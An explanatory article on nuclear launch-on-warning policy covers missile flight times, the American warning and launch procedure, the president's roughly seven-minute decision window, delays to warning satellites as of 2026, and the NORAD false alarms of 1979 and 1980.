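# Launch on warning and human judgment in nuclear decisions measured in minutes

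## Why nuclear missiles leave only minutes to decide

Launch on warning is the practice of firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an enemy attack and before the first enemy warhead lands. The National Security Archive (2019), a private research group that publishes declassified records, traces its place in American strategy to the late 1970s, and Russia very probably has a similar option. The practice exists because a missile can cross from one continent to the other in about half an hour. Most of that time goes to detecting the missile, working out where it is heading, contacting the president and passing an order to the crews who would fire back. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a short briefing for members of Congress, reports that analysts estimate an American president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and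 choose. The attack might also not be real, since American warning systems have produced false alarms several times.

### Flight times

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and has a range of more than 5,500 kilometers. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome Missile Threats* (2025), China has 400 of them and Russia has 350, and they can reach every part of the United States. The rocket motors burn for only the first four to seven minutes, according to Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, a timeline by a former American missile launch officer. The rest of the flight is ballistic, meaning that the warheads coast through space to the target on a path already fixed by their speed and gravity. Because distance and gravity determine the flight time, estimates of it have barely changed. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent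 False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two senators, gave the time from launch to impact as about 30 minutes. Almost four decades later, Blair estimated that the first Russian warheads would land after 27 to 30 minutes.

Submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) can arrive sooner, since the submarine can carry them close to the target before firing. How much sooner depends on where the submarine is, and official sources tend to be vague about it. Hart and Goldwater wrote only that the time could be short, and less than an ICBM's. The Lexington Institute's *Non-Nuclear Missile Answers New Targeting Needs* gives a flight time of 15 minutes over 1,500 nautical miles (about 2,800 kilometers) for a proposed conventional submarine-launched missile. The paper promotes that missile, which is a different weapon, so the figure is only a rough guide to SLBM flight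 times.

In theory a submarine crew could cut the time further by firing on a depressed trajectory, a flatter path that takes less time to fly. Gronlund and Wright (1992), in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, calculated that the American and ex-Soviet missiles of the day could hit bomber bases this way from about 2,000 kilometers, and possibly from 3,000. Flights that short would take about as long as bombers need to escape or ICBMs need to launch. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) had already judged that Soviet SLBMs would fly standard trajectories. The two findings are compatible because Gronlund and Wright assessed the missiles' capabilities, while the CIA assessed how the Soviet navy was likely to use them.

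Hart and Goldwater worried that submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) would hit ground-based radars and command posts first. The missiles could destroy a large part of them, so the United States might have full use of its warning system only for the short time between detection and first impact.

### Why silos create the deadline

American ICBMs sit in hardened underground silos whose locations adversaries know. Hardening helps if a warhead lands some distance away, but modern warheads land close to their targets. The Los Alamos Study Group's *The Implications of Trident for START III and Beyond* reproduces a briefing on American submarine-launched ballistic missiles and Russian silos. The briefing rates a 100-kiloton warhead as very effective against a silo if half of the warheads fired land within 50 meters of the aim point.

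*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, explains why this puts pressure on the ICBMs in particular. The United States can detect warheads on their way to the silos, cannot move the missiles to safety, and has a command system that can fire them promptly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* puts the launch process at two minutes for ICBMs and twelve for SLBMs. A president who hears that warheads are heading for the silos must therefore launch the ICBMs before the warheads arrive or risk losing them.

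With enough warning, crews can fly bombers somewhere safe without attacking anybody, and a bomber already on its way to a target can turn back. Warrior Maven's *Nuclear Speed* notes that nobody can call back an ICBM or destroy it in flight. This difference troubled American officials before the first missile-warning radars were working. In a study that the National Security Archive has published, National Security Council planners doubted that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on the strength of a warning system alone. Chambers and colleagues point out, however, that the United States does not keep its bombers on alert today, so they need time to get ready.

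Submarines at sea are under no such pressure, because an attacker cannot find them. *MX Missile Basing*, a study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, reports that some modern submarines are so quiet that, even in a calm sea, they are no louder than the background noise from 100 yards away. A searcher can instead send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but doubling the distance to the submarine cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength or less, and whales and schools of fish return echoes too.

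The same study then assumes, for the sake of argument, that searchers locate one submarine every hour and the attacker saves up the sightings for a single salvo. An hour after a sighting, the submarine may be anywhere within 5 miles, an area that one nuclear weapon with a 5-mile kill radius can cover. After two hours the radius is 10 miles and covering the area takes four weapons; after three hours it takes nine. Destroying 20 of the fleet's 50 submarines therefore takes 1 + 4 + 9 + … + 400 = 2,870 weapons, even with 100 search craft working around the clock and almost no false detections. The example fleet also consists of small diesel-electric boats, which must regularly raise a mast above the water to run their engines. The nuclear-powered submarines that carry American SLBMs don't need to, so finding them would be harder still.

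Survivable forces, which an attacker cannot expect to destroy in a first strike, can give leaders more time to decide. In Blair's reconstruction, American submarines start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when the first Russian warheads have already exploded. The deadline therefore comes mainly from the missiles in silos, but Chambers and colleagues add that a president who expected to die in the attack, or to lose contact with the forces, might also feel pressed to give an order while it was still possible.

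### How a warning takes shape

An early-warning system consists of satellites, radars, computers and the command posts where people assess the sensor data. Infrared satellites are the first to detect a missile, by its very hot exhaust plume, about a minute after launch in Blair's timeline. The American satellites launched from the early 1970s orbit at about 22,000 miles, according to the reference text *Missile Warning*. Their successor, the Space Based Infrared System, also has sensors on long elliptical orbits to detect submarine launches from around the North Pole, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that its high-orbit scanners are three times as sensitive as the old ones. The system compares each hot spot with the infrared signatures of missiles from earlier launches.

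When the motors burn out, the plume disappears and ground radars take over. A radar bounces radio waves off the missile itself, so it can't detect the missile until it rises above the horizon. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 manual from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The manual lists warning radars in Alaska, Massachusetts, California, Greenland and England. According to Blair, the radars detect ICBMs 10 to 15 minutes into the flight. Hart and Goldwater expected radars to detect SLBMs fired from off the American coasts within minutes of launch.

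In the 1960s, only radars provided warning, and they gave about fifteen minutes. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, assured a senator in 1961 that this was enough time to assess the warning, convene the president and the other decision-makers, transmit an order, and launch the alert bombers and some of the missiles. The National Security Archive's commentary on the records calls the same fifteen minutes hardly enough. Satellites nearly doubled the warning time.

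They also made a cross-check possible. Under the rule of dual phenomenology, an attack report needs confirmation from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, in practice an infrared satellite and a radar. A false signal in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Sunlight can look like a missile plume to a satellite, but it gives no radar echo. Hart and Goldwater record that in October 1979 an American radar picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch and impact report. The rocket body had no burning motor for a satellite to detect.

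The rule uses up scarce time, because in an ICBM attack the radar's confirmation comes when a third to a half of the flight is already over. Its protection also depends on the two sources failing independently, but their data pass through shared computers and communication lines. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America, told the two senators that a fault in this equipment might send out false data two or three times a year.

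People therefore evaluate the sensor data before reaching any conclusion. In the process Chambers and colleagues describe, analysts first interpret the data in light of the international situation (a massive attack is less believable in a calm period than in the middle of a war), and a conference then brings in other sources. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, the assessment combines sensor information with the NORAD commander's judgment of whether that information is valid.

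### Why false alarms are unavoidable

A warning satellite checks for missiles many times an hour for years, and someone has to set the threshold at which it reports a bright spot as a possible launch. Lowering the threshold helps it detect faint missile plumes but also causes more false alarms. In a hypothetical case, a sensor that checks its field of view every ten seconds makes about 3 million checks a year, so an error rate of one in a million still produces about three false alarms a year. Raising the threshold enough to cut that rate tenfold would reduce false alarms to about one every three years, but the satellite would miss some dim launches.

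Many natural events could look like missile launches to a satellite. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2008) describes how sunlight reflects toward a satellite, as if from a mirror, when the sun, the Earth and the satellite line up almost exactly. If a storm front were moving through at the time, the sun might light up its thunderheads one after another, which could look like several launches.

A nuclear-armed state has little choice about its warning threshold, because a missed attack could destroy it. The American system has to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and Hart and Goldwater show how often that sensitivity led command posts to confer. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 routine conferences about events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 about detections that might have been a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69,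 which meant evaluating a possible attack every two or three days. None of the detections in either period was an actual attack.

Better technology shifts the trade-off between speed and false reports but does not remove it. According to the Strategic Command manual that Hayes analyzes, the balance can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." The manual sets the balance differently for different users. Troops within range of short-range missiles get the fastest possible report and accept more false ones, which makes sense because a false alarm only sends them to a shelter. Warning meant for the president must be "unambiguous," a word the manual repeats so often that Hayes suspects a degree of delusion.

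### Launching or waiting

Launch on warning means firing while the enemy's missiles are still in the air. It differs from riding out an attack, which means absorbing it and then deciding on retaliation with the forces that survive. It also differs from preemption, which means striking first because intelligence suggests that an attack is coming.

"Launch under attack" is usually another name for launch on warning. According to the National Security Archive, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both during the Cold War as a launch between the detection of an attack and the arrival of the first warhead. Some writers distinguish them. Blair writes that Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, reserved "launch under attack" for a delayed reaction, in which senior commanders who held authority in advance had to wait for confirmation of an attack but not for evidence of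 massive destruction. Chambers and colleagues found both terms so loaded that they used "employ before destruction" instead.

A president who launches before impact can use the silo-based missiles, but must rely on sensor data and a few minutes' analysis. If that evidence is wrong, the president has started a nuclear war with weapons that nobody can recall. Waiting will soon show for certain whether the attack was real. But if it was, most of the silo-based missiles may be gone, perhaps along with much of the command system, and any reply will have to come from submarines and any bombers that escaped.

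The pressure to decide quickly depends on the size of the attack. Chambers and colleagues argue that a strike on a few silos would create very little pressure, since hundreds of ICBMs would remain, and that only a massive strike with a high chance of success would make time critical. They think such a strike is extremely unlikely, but it is the case for which the United States keeps the option to launch early. Critics and defenders disagree about whether that option is worth the risk.

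Two people have to exercise judgment, a duty officer and a national leader. The duty officer, at a warning center or command post, looks at the data within moments of their arrival and has to say whether they show an attack. C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021) describes a crew in Colorado that identified a real attack and gave American forces time to take cover. The leader decides how to respond, and in the United States the president alone has that authority. The president will probably never look at the raw data and has to rely on other people's interpretation of them, but no rule requires a president to respond before the warheads land.

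## The American launch procedure, minute by minute

Blair's timeline starts when the first missile leaves Russia. He allots about ten minutes to detecting and reporting the attack, seven to the president's deliberations and ten to carrying out a launch order.

| Minutes after launch | Who or what acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites | Detect the exhaust plume and send the data to warning teams |
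| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command | Report their first level of confidence that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | Pentagon war room or Strategic Command | Notifies the president and connects advisers |
| 9 to 10 | Head of Strategic Command | Briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 17 | President | Deliberates, while radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
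| 17 to 17.5 | President and war room | President chooses an option and proves their identity |
| 18 to 20 | War room | Writes and transmits the launch order |
| 20 to 22 | Missile crews | Check the order, aim and unlock the missiles, send launch signals |
| 22 to 27 | ICBMs | Leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads | Begin to explode in the United States |

### Reaching the president

After satellites detect a launch, the warning teams have about three minutes to report no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America. They have only infrared data at that point, because the ground radars will not pick up the missiles for at least another six minutes. Medium confidence is enough to trigger the call to the president. The president therefore hears about the attack and the options for responding before a second kind of sensor has confirmed it.

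Who notifies the president depends on who is available. NORAD answers to the Secretary of Defense, so the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, may first ask the secretary for approval to notify the president. If the secretary is unavailable, the war room can go straight to the president or to a White House contact such as the national security adviser. Strategic Command can also notify the president and may start the emergency conference first. Blair adds that a head of Strategic Command who has a good rapport with the president might simply call the president's cell phone. Having several routes makes it less likely that one missed call will use up the five minutes, but a private call leaves out everyone else who should be on the conference.

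The conference should include the chairman or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and ten other senior people, among them the secretaries of defense and state. They take part only if they join in time, and according to Blair some have failed to do so in exercises and in real events. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views.

An adviser who joins in time may still be of little help. Chambers and colleagues found that military staff rehearse the procedure routinely, but most of the people likely to advise a president have had very little exposure to it. The procedure's vocabulary and rules could confuse even officials used to making decisions under pressure.

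A president could decide after hearing only one recommendation, from the head of Strategic Command. That officer has about a minute to describe the threat, explain the options and their consequences (mainly how many Russian civilians would die), and recommend a response.

### Carrying out the order

A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football," a suitcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared war plans. The Congressional Research Service notes that a president with enough time could ask Strategic Command for a plan that is not in the book. Seven minutes is unlikely to be enough, so in practice the president can pick a prepared plan or hold off.

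A president who decides to launch tells the war room which option to carry out. The war room responds with a challenge, and the president answers with codes from the "biscuit," an identity card that presidents are supposed to carry at all times. A president who has lost the card might fail this check. The check establishes only who is speaking, not whether the attack is real, so a president who has believed a false alarm would pass.

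The war room then writes the launch order, which is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen option, the launch time, the codes that unlock the weapons and further codes that show the order is genuine. The order goes directly to the submarine, ICBM and bomber crews, and at the same time to their commanders.

Strategic Command's main task at this stage is to retransmit the order. Blair knew of an exercise in which it mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one, but he does not say when this happened or how anyone caught the mistake. The crews check each message against codes they hold, which should stop a mislabeled order unless it carries valid codes.

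If an attack disables the war room, an alternate command center near Camp David is formally next in line, followed by a command aircraft that waits near Washington or trails the president on trips. Blair expects Strategic Command's headquarters near Omaha would take over in practice, because it is always on high alert and better prepared.

The ICBMs leave their silos over five minutes in a preprogrammed sequence. The last one leaves at minute 27, which is also the earliest Blair expects a Russian warhead to explode on American soil. The schedule has no slack, so any extra time spent finding the president reduces the president's time to think by the same amount.

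### Calculating the decision window

The decision window is the time left to the president after subtracting everything that other people and machines have to do:

**Decision window = flight time − time to detect, assess and brief − time to authenticate, transmit and fire**

For an ICBM attack, using the shorter end of Blair's range of flight times:

**27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes**

In the second ten minutes, authenticating the president takes half a minute, writing and sending the order takes two and a half, the crews' work takes two, and the missiles take five to leave.

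The evidence is still changing during those seven minutes. If the radars detect the missiles at minute 10, the president has confirmation from both kinds of sensor throughout. If they detect them at minute 15, the president has only two minutes to weigh a confirmed attack.

An SLBM fired from close to the American coast could arrive in about half the time of an ICBM. With a 15-minute flight, the same calculation gives:

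**15 − 10 − 10 = −5 minutes**

The president would have had to decide five minutes before the briefing ended. Launching only the first ICBM doesn't help much, since that takes five minutes from the decision, and 15 − 10 − 5 leaves no time to decide. Radars might detect an SLBM sooner than an ICBM, but Blair's first ten minutes include no wait for radar, so earlier detection would improve the evidence without giving the president more time.

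SLBMs fired from offshore might well hit Washington before they hit the silos, which are far inland. The order would then have to leave Washington before impact there, but the missiles could launch later. Authenticating and sending the order takes three minutes, so the president has 15 − 10 − 3 = 2 minutes. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying case for decision time. If the president died, the authority to retaliate would pass down the line of succession set by law.

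### Why published estimates differ

Estimates of the president's time range from two minutes to nearly ten, although the sources broadly agree about the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's figure of less than ten minutes is an upper limit that assumes a flight of about 30 minutes and allows time for mechanical and administrative steps. Blair's steps give the same limit if the first warhead lands at minute 30 instead of minute 27 (30 − 10 − 10 = 10).

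The lowest figure comes from *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis's timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes." Lewis also assumes a 30-minute flight, but subtracts the time needed to determine that an attack is under way and check for a false alarm. Blair's briefing begins before the radars have contributed to that check. If the president's time were counted from minute 15, when the last radar confirmation arrives, Blair's schedule would also leave two minutes. The different starting points therefore probably explain most of the gap. Lewis's estimate has also varied, and a 2016 article put the window at four minutes.

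The length of the decision window also depends on how many missiles the president wants to save. If the president decides within seven minutes, the whole ICBM salvo can leave before the first impact. A president willing to get only the first missiles out before impact could wait until minute 22, which extends the window to 12 minutes, but many of the others might then be destroyed in their silos.

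These figures are estimates of how long people would take to do things they have only done in exercises. An error of one minute at each of four steps could turn seven minutes into three.

### Who can stop a launch order

The Congressional Research Service traces the president's sole authority over American nuclear weapons to the constitutional role of commander in chief. The president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress, and neither can overrule a launch order. General John Hyten, as head of Strategic Command, described his job as giving advice. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that the chairman was part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

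Milley also wrote that the chairman would join a "decision conference" to authenticate the order and make sure the president was fully informed. In Blair's account, the order can reach the crews without the chairman's direct involvement, and the chairman may not be on the line. Both accounts could be right. Milley describes the intended process, which would be easier to follow in a crisis lasting hours, while Blair describes what can happen when the process has to finish in minutes.

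General Robert Kehler, another former head of Strategic Command, has pointed out that officers must obey an order only if it is legal and comes from a competent authority. A legal nuclear strike must be necessary and proportionate, and must distinguish military targets from civilians. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts on these points to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Consultation takes time, so this safeguard is weakest when the president has the least time to think. An officer who raised a doubt at minute 17 would use up the minutes needed to launch the missiles in time.

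Some members of Congress want to limit the president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch, through bills such as the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2023. They are mainly concerned about a president using nuclear weapons first. Critics of sole authority generally accept that there would be no time to consult Congress during a nuclear attack.

The president's role is exclusive and unusually detailed. In most military operations, a president sets the objectives and leaves commanders to carry them out. Chambers and colleagues explain that a nuclear order requires the president to approve a specific course of action, although a president could in theory delegate the authority.

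### The objection that launch is not the default

In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research center, Chambers and colleagues object to timelines of this kind. The study appeared four months before Blair's 2019 timeline, but it cites an earlier Blair publication as an example of the usual picture. In that picture, an attack leads to an assessment, then a set of options, then a choice that the forces carry out, and everyone hurries from one step to the next.

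Chambers and colleagues think the usual picture gets the order of events wrong. In their view, leaders would go back and forth between working out what was happening and considering how to respond, because a better understanding of the attack changes which responses make sense. Chambers and colleagues also think the usual picture treats a launch as the expected outcome. They argue that a launch is one of several possibilities, even after warning of a large attack.

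Seven minutes is the longest a president can wait and still launch all the ICBMs, but the president may decide not to launch. When the time runs out, the president loses the option of using some or all of the ICBMs, but the submarines at sea can still retaliate. A timeline that ends in a launch can wrongly suggest that the president has to choose within seven minutes or not at all.

Their point about going back and forth is less convincing for a massive attack on the silos. Chambers and colleagues write that the process would be most iterative when there was less time pressure, and they agree that in this extreme case the president would have only minutes and would most likely use a prepared plan. Some steps can happen in only one order, since the crews can't authenticate a message before it is sent. Blair's timeline still leaves some room for reconsideration, because the president receives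 updates and may talk to advisers between minutes 10 and 17, which might be enough time to go back and forth once or twice.

The procedure can also put pressure on a president who is legally free to wait. Chambers and colleagues report that the scripts for these conferences had recently become more conversational and "less interrogative," and that training focused less on a large-scale attack. These improvements suggest that the older scripts put pressure on the president to answer. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, has described the system as built for speed rather than for debating the decision.

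It is hard to know how strong this pressure would be, because no president has ever had to make this decision during a real attack. Chambers and colleagues relied on exercises with a plausible scenario and on 33 unattributed interviews with current and former officials and other experts. Blair relied at least partly on personal knowledge of the system.

### Warning satellites in 2026

The first ten minutes of the timeline depend on satellites that the United States is now replacing. In September 2026 the Space Force retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which had watched for missile launches since the 1970s (Albon, 2026, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*). High-orbit warning now relies on the Space Based Infrared System. It has ten satellites and sensors, some of them carried on other spacecraft, according to *Missile Warning Satellites*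 (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

The next generation of missile warning satellites is behind schedule. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) reported that the first launch had slipped from late 2025 to March 2026 at the earliest. The satellite was ready in January 2026, according to Space Systems Command, the part of the Space Force that buys its satellites. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the plan by then was to launch it in May on a Vulcan rocket.

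In February, however, a Vulcan rocket had a booster problem, and the Space Force paused its Vulcan launches. Breaking Defense's *Vulcan grounding could impact multiple Space Force, NRO satellite launches* (2026) listed the warning satellite among those most likely to be delayed or moved to another rocket. In October, the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026). Jewett's *ULA Vulcan Rocket Suffers Anomaly During First Amazon Leo Launch* (2026) reported that Vulcan had another anomaly when it returned to flight in November with a commercial payload.

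The Space Force also wants to cancel two new satellites that would watch the northern polar region. It had planned to launch them in September 2028 and September 2030, according to Defense Daily's *Space Force Again Moves To Terminate Next-Generation Missile Warning Polar Satellite Program*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Proposes Canceling Polar Missile Warning Program* reports that the service expects larger numbers of cheaper satellites in low and medium orbits to cover the region. In June 2026 a Senate committee tried to block the cancellation.

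The satellites in high orbit are vulnerable because they are few and each stays above the same spot on Earth, so an enemy knows where to find them. GAO reports that the Space Development Agency plans to build at least 300 to 500 of the cheaper satellites in low orbit, so losing one would matter much less. But each can observe a given area for only about ten minutes at a time and needs replacing after about five years. By April 2026 the agency had launched eight demonstration satellites for tracking missiles, and GAO found that it was overestimating how ready some of its technology was.

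These delays do not change the seven-minute estimate as long as the existing satellites keep working, but the United States will depend on a small number of them for longer. Losing one or two could slow detection or leave gaps in coverage.

### Whether newer weapons shorten the window

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can maneuver on the way to their targets. They threaten the decision window because they are hard to track, not because of their speed, which ICBM warheads already exceed. Warning teams can calculate roughly where a ballistic warhead will land, but a hypersonic glider can change course, and GAO reports that current American satellites cannot easily detect, identify or track such weapons.

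If a large rocket launches the glider, satellites should still detect its exhaust plume. The glider then flies much lower than a ballistic warhead, so it comes over a ground radar's horizon later. In Blair's timeline the president's briefing doesn't wait for the radars, so late radar detection would not by itself shorten the seven minutes. But the president would have less time with confirmation from both satellites and radars. If the radars detected nothing until after minute 17, the president would have to order a launch on the satellites' infrared evidence alone or risk losing some of the ICBMs.

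Uncertainty could also slow the first assessment. If the warning teams needed three more minutes to decide whether a maneuvering weapon was heading for North America, the window would shrink to 27 − 13 − 10 = 4 minutes. Chambers and colleagues warned in 2019 that advanced cruise missiles and fast maneuvering weapons might shorten the time to respond in this way, and that systems able to track them were many years off.

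Stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president no time to decide before they hit. Blair expects that such missiles, launched from Russian submarines off the American coast, would probably reach their targets undetected, so the president would have no warning on which to launch. A small number of cruise missiles or gliders could not destroy hundreds of silos. They are a greater danger to command posts, radars and the president, because a few hits on them could do much more damage to the American ability to respond.

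New satellites may recover some of the lost time. The low-orbit system should be able to track a glider by the heat it gives off in the atmosphere, and two test versions of a sensor for tracking hypersonic and ballistic missiles are already in orbit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Push for More New Sensors to Track Hypersonic and Ballistic Missiles*, the Senate committee wants at least 45 of these sensors. They would give warning teams a longer and more accurate track, but they detect infrared, as the high-orbit satellites do, so the second confirmation would still have to come from radar.

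## The American false alarms of November 1979 and June 1980

In Blair's timeline, warning teams decide within minutes whether an attack is real, and the rest of the procedure depends on their judgment. Four times between October 1979 and June 1980, a warning looked serious enough for them to bring in senior officers, but North America was not under attack any of those times. NORAD's own equipment caused two of the warnings. On November 9, 1979, its computers displayed a simulated Soviet attack as if it were real, and on June 3, 1980, a faulty chip sent out false reports of missiles.

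### Three levels of conference

Four command posts assessed warnings at the time: NORAD in Colorado, Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the Pentagon's war room and an alternate war room in Maryland. When data suggested a possible attack, their officers joined a conference call. The calls had three levels, each bringing in more senior people.

| Conference | Who joins | Purpose | Held in 1979 | Held January to June 1980 |
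|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the four posts | Decide whether the data show a threat to North America | 1,544 routine, 78 on possible threats | 2,159 routine, 69 on possible threats |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and take first steps to protect forces | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Respond to a threat that persists | 0 | 0 |

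Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts held about 37 display conferences on possible threats for every threat assessment conference, and had never held a missile attack conference. Duty officers therefore settled nearly all of these cases among themselves. A display conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the available data showed a threat.

These counts give little information about faults inside the system. Every routine conference followed a sensor detection or a change to the sensors themselves. Nobody kept records of false data from computers or communications lines until June 1980.

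Threat assessment conferences also happened before 1979. William Odom, an Army colonel, was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, and the war room included him in these calls. His *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) records the third conference of 1978, on June 21. It lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer error in a radar system.

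An old rocket body set off a false alarm at four in the morning in October 1979. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo written the same day, Odom (1979) reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated with high confidence that a submarine-launched ballistic missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened as NORAD repeated that it had high confidence in the system, and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

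Under the rules, the duty officer in the war room should have started another kind of call to bring in Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The officer considered it but held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. That decision was correct. Odom pointed out that the White House could have connected the president instantly, but that the data he heard would have been too uncertain for a confident decision.

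A real launch caused the conference of March 1980. The Soviet Union fired four SLBMs from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as part of troop training. The area where one of them might land, which warning officers call a threat fan, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), the call ended after five minutes, when it was clear that the missiles were landing in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. SAC had changed its readiness two minutes before the call began.

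### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

In November 1979 NORAD was testing new warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test used a simulation of World War III that contained hundreds of artificial launch messages and was meant to run on an offline backup system. Some of the simulated data got into the live system, which automatically sent a warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain.

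Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary, calls this a distortion. The software was already running as part of a test, and nobody could explain how its output had reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. Four months later, the commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

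The simulated attack looked realistic, as intended. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown sent Carter a secret explanation, and Odom forwarded it to Brzezinski on November 21 in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and were right to begin alerting others.

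Within 60 seconds, however, officers at SAC and in the war room had noticed signs that were inconsistent with a mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 SLBMs on the way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none of them, and the satellites, also working, had detected no launches. The officers could compare these sources because SAC and the war room received satellite data and some radar data directly, as well as NORAD's processed version.

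Brown reported that the conference reached a firm conclusion less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes between the appearance of the test data and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The figures may differ because officers on the call agreed that the data were false before NORAD issued its assessment. If the first alarm had come one minute after a real launch, as in Blair's timeline, the conclusion would have come between minutes 7 and 9, shortly before the president's briefing.

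In the meantime, NORAD launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the plane from which a president could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or Brown on board. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), which told NATO allies about the incident, said that the fighters carried no nuclear weapons and turned back within minutes.

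Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted to the November alarm. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) describes ICBM crews on their highest alert and bomber crews boarding their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their alert. Brown's version is probably right, because he gave it in a secret report to the president within two weeks, and he did not hide SAC's alert from Carter the following June. Later writers may have confused the two alarms, since bomber crews did board their planes in June.

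The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter within days. In *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (1979), he wrote that the false signal was "fraught with a tremendous danger" and asked what kind of mechanism could allow it. Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign, since NATO was about to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe. The American reply called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable." Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, found that insulting. He thought the Soviet worry was reasonable and was disturbed by American complacency about false alerts, which were not rare.

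Brown had assured Carter that the error could not recur, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. Less than four months later, test data passed as real twice in two days. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that on March 5 the software at a new radar processed a simulated target as a real one. On March 6 a satellite ground station in Australia sent out test data as real because a switch was in the wrong position.

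Officers handled both errors in display conferences, and no forces reacted. NORAD had given the other posts 72 hours' notice of the March 6 test and opened a voice line to them beforehand, so everyone concerned learned of the mistake immediately. Test data still entered the live system, but the advance notice made the false warning much easier to recognize.

### June 3, 1980, minute by minute

The June 3 alarm lasted much longer, although the numbers on the screens were far less convincing. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, gives the times of many events. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's memo to Carter four days after the alarm, supplies most of the missile counts. The table uses Washington time.

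| Time (a.m.) | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC | Screen shows 2 SLBMs and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC | Duty controller sends alert crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD | Reports that no sensor has detected a launch |
| About 2:29 | SAC | Crews receive orders to shut down the engines but stay on board |
| 2:31 | SAC | Screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 2:37 | War room | Screen shows 200 SLBMs |
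| 2:39 | War room | Duty officer convenes a missile display conference |
| 2:40 | NORAD | Assesses the information as false |
| 2:49 | War room | Duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command | Its airborne command post takes off |
| 2:54 | NORAD | Formally reports "no" confidence that there is an attack |
| 2:57 | War room | The conference ends |
| 2:58 | SAC | The alert ends, and crews return to barracks |

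SAC's staff telephoned NORAD soon after the first numbers appeared, and NORAD told them it had no sign of SLBMs. The duty controller sent the crews to their bombers and tankers anyway. Brown explained to Carter that SAC took this step even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because the aircraft would need every available minute to escape a real attack.

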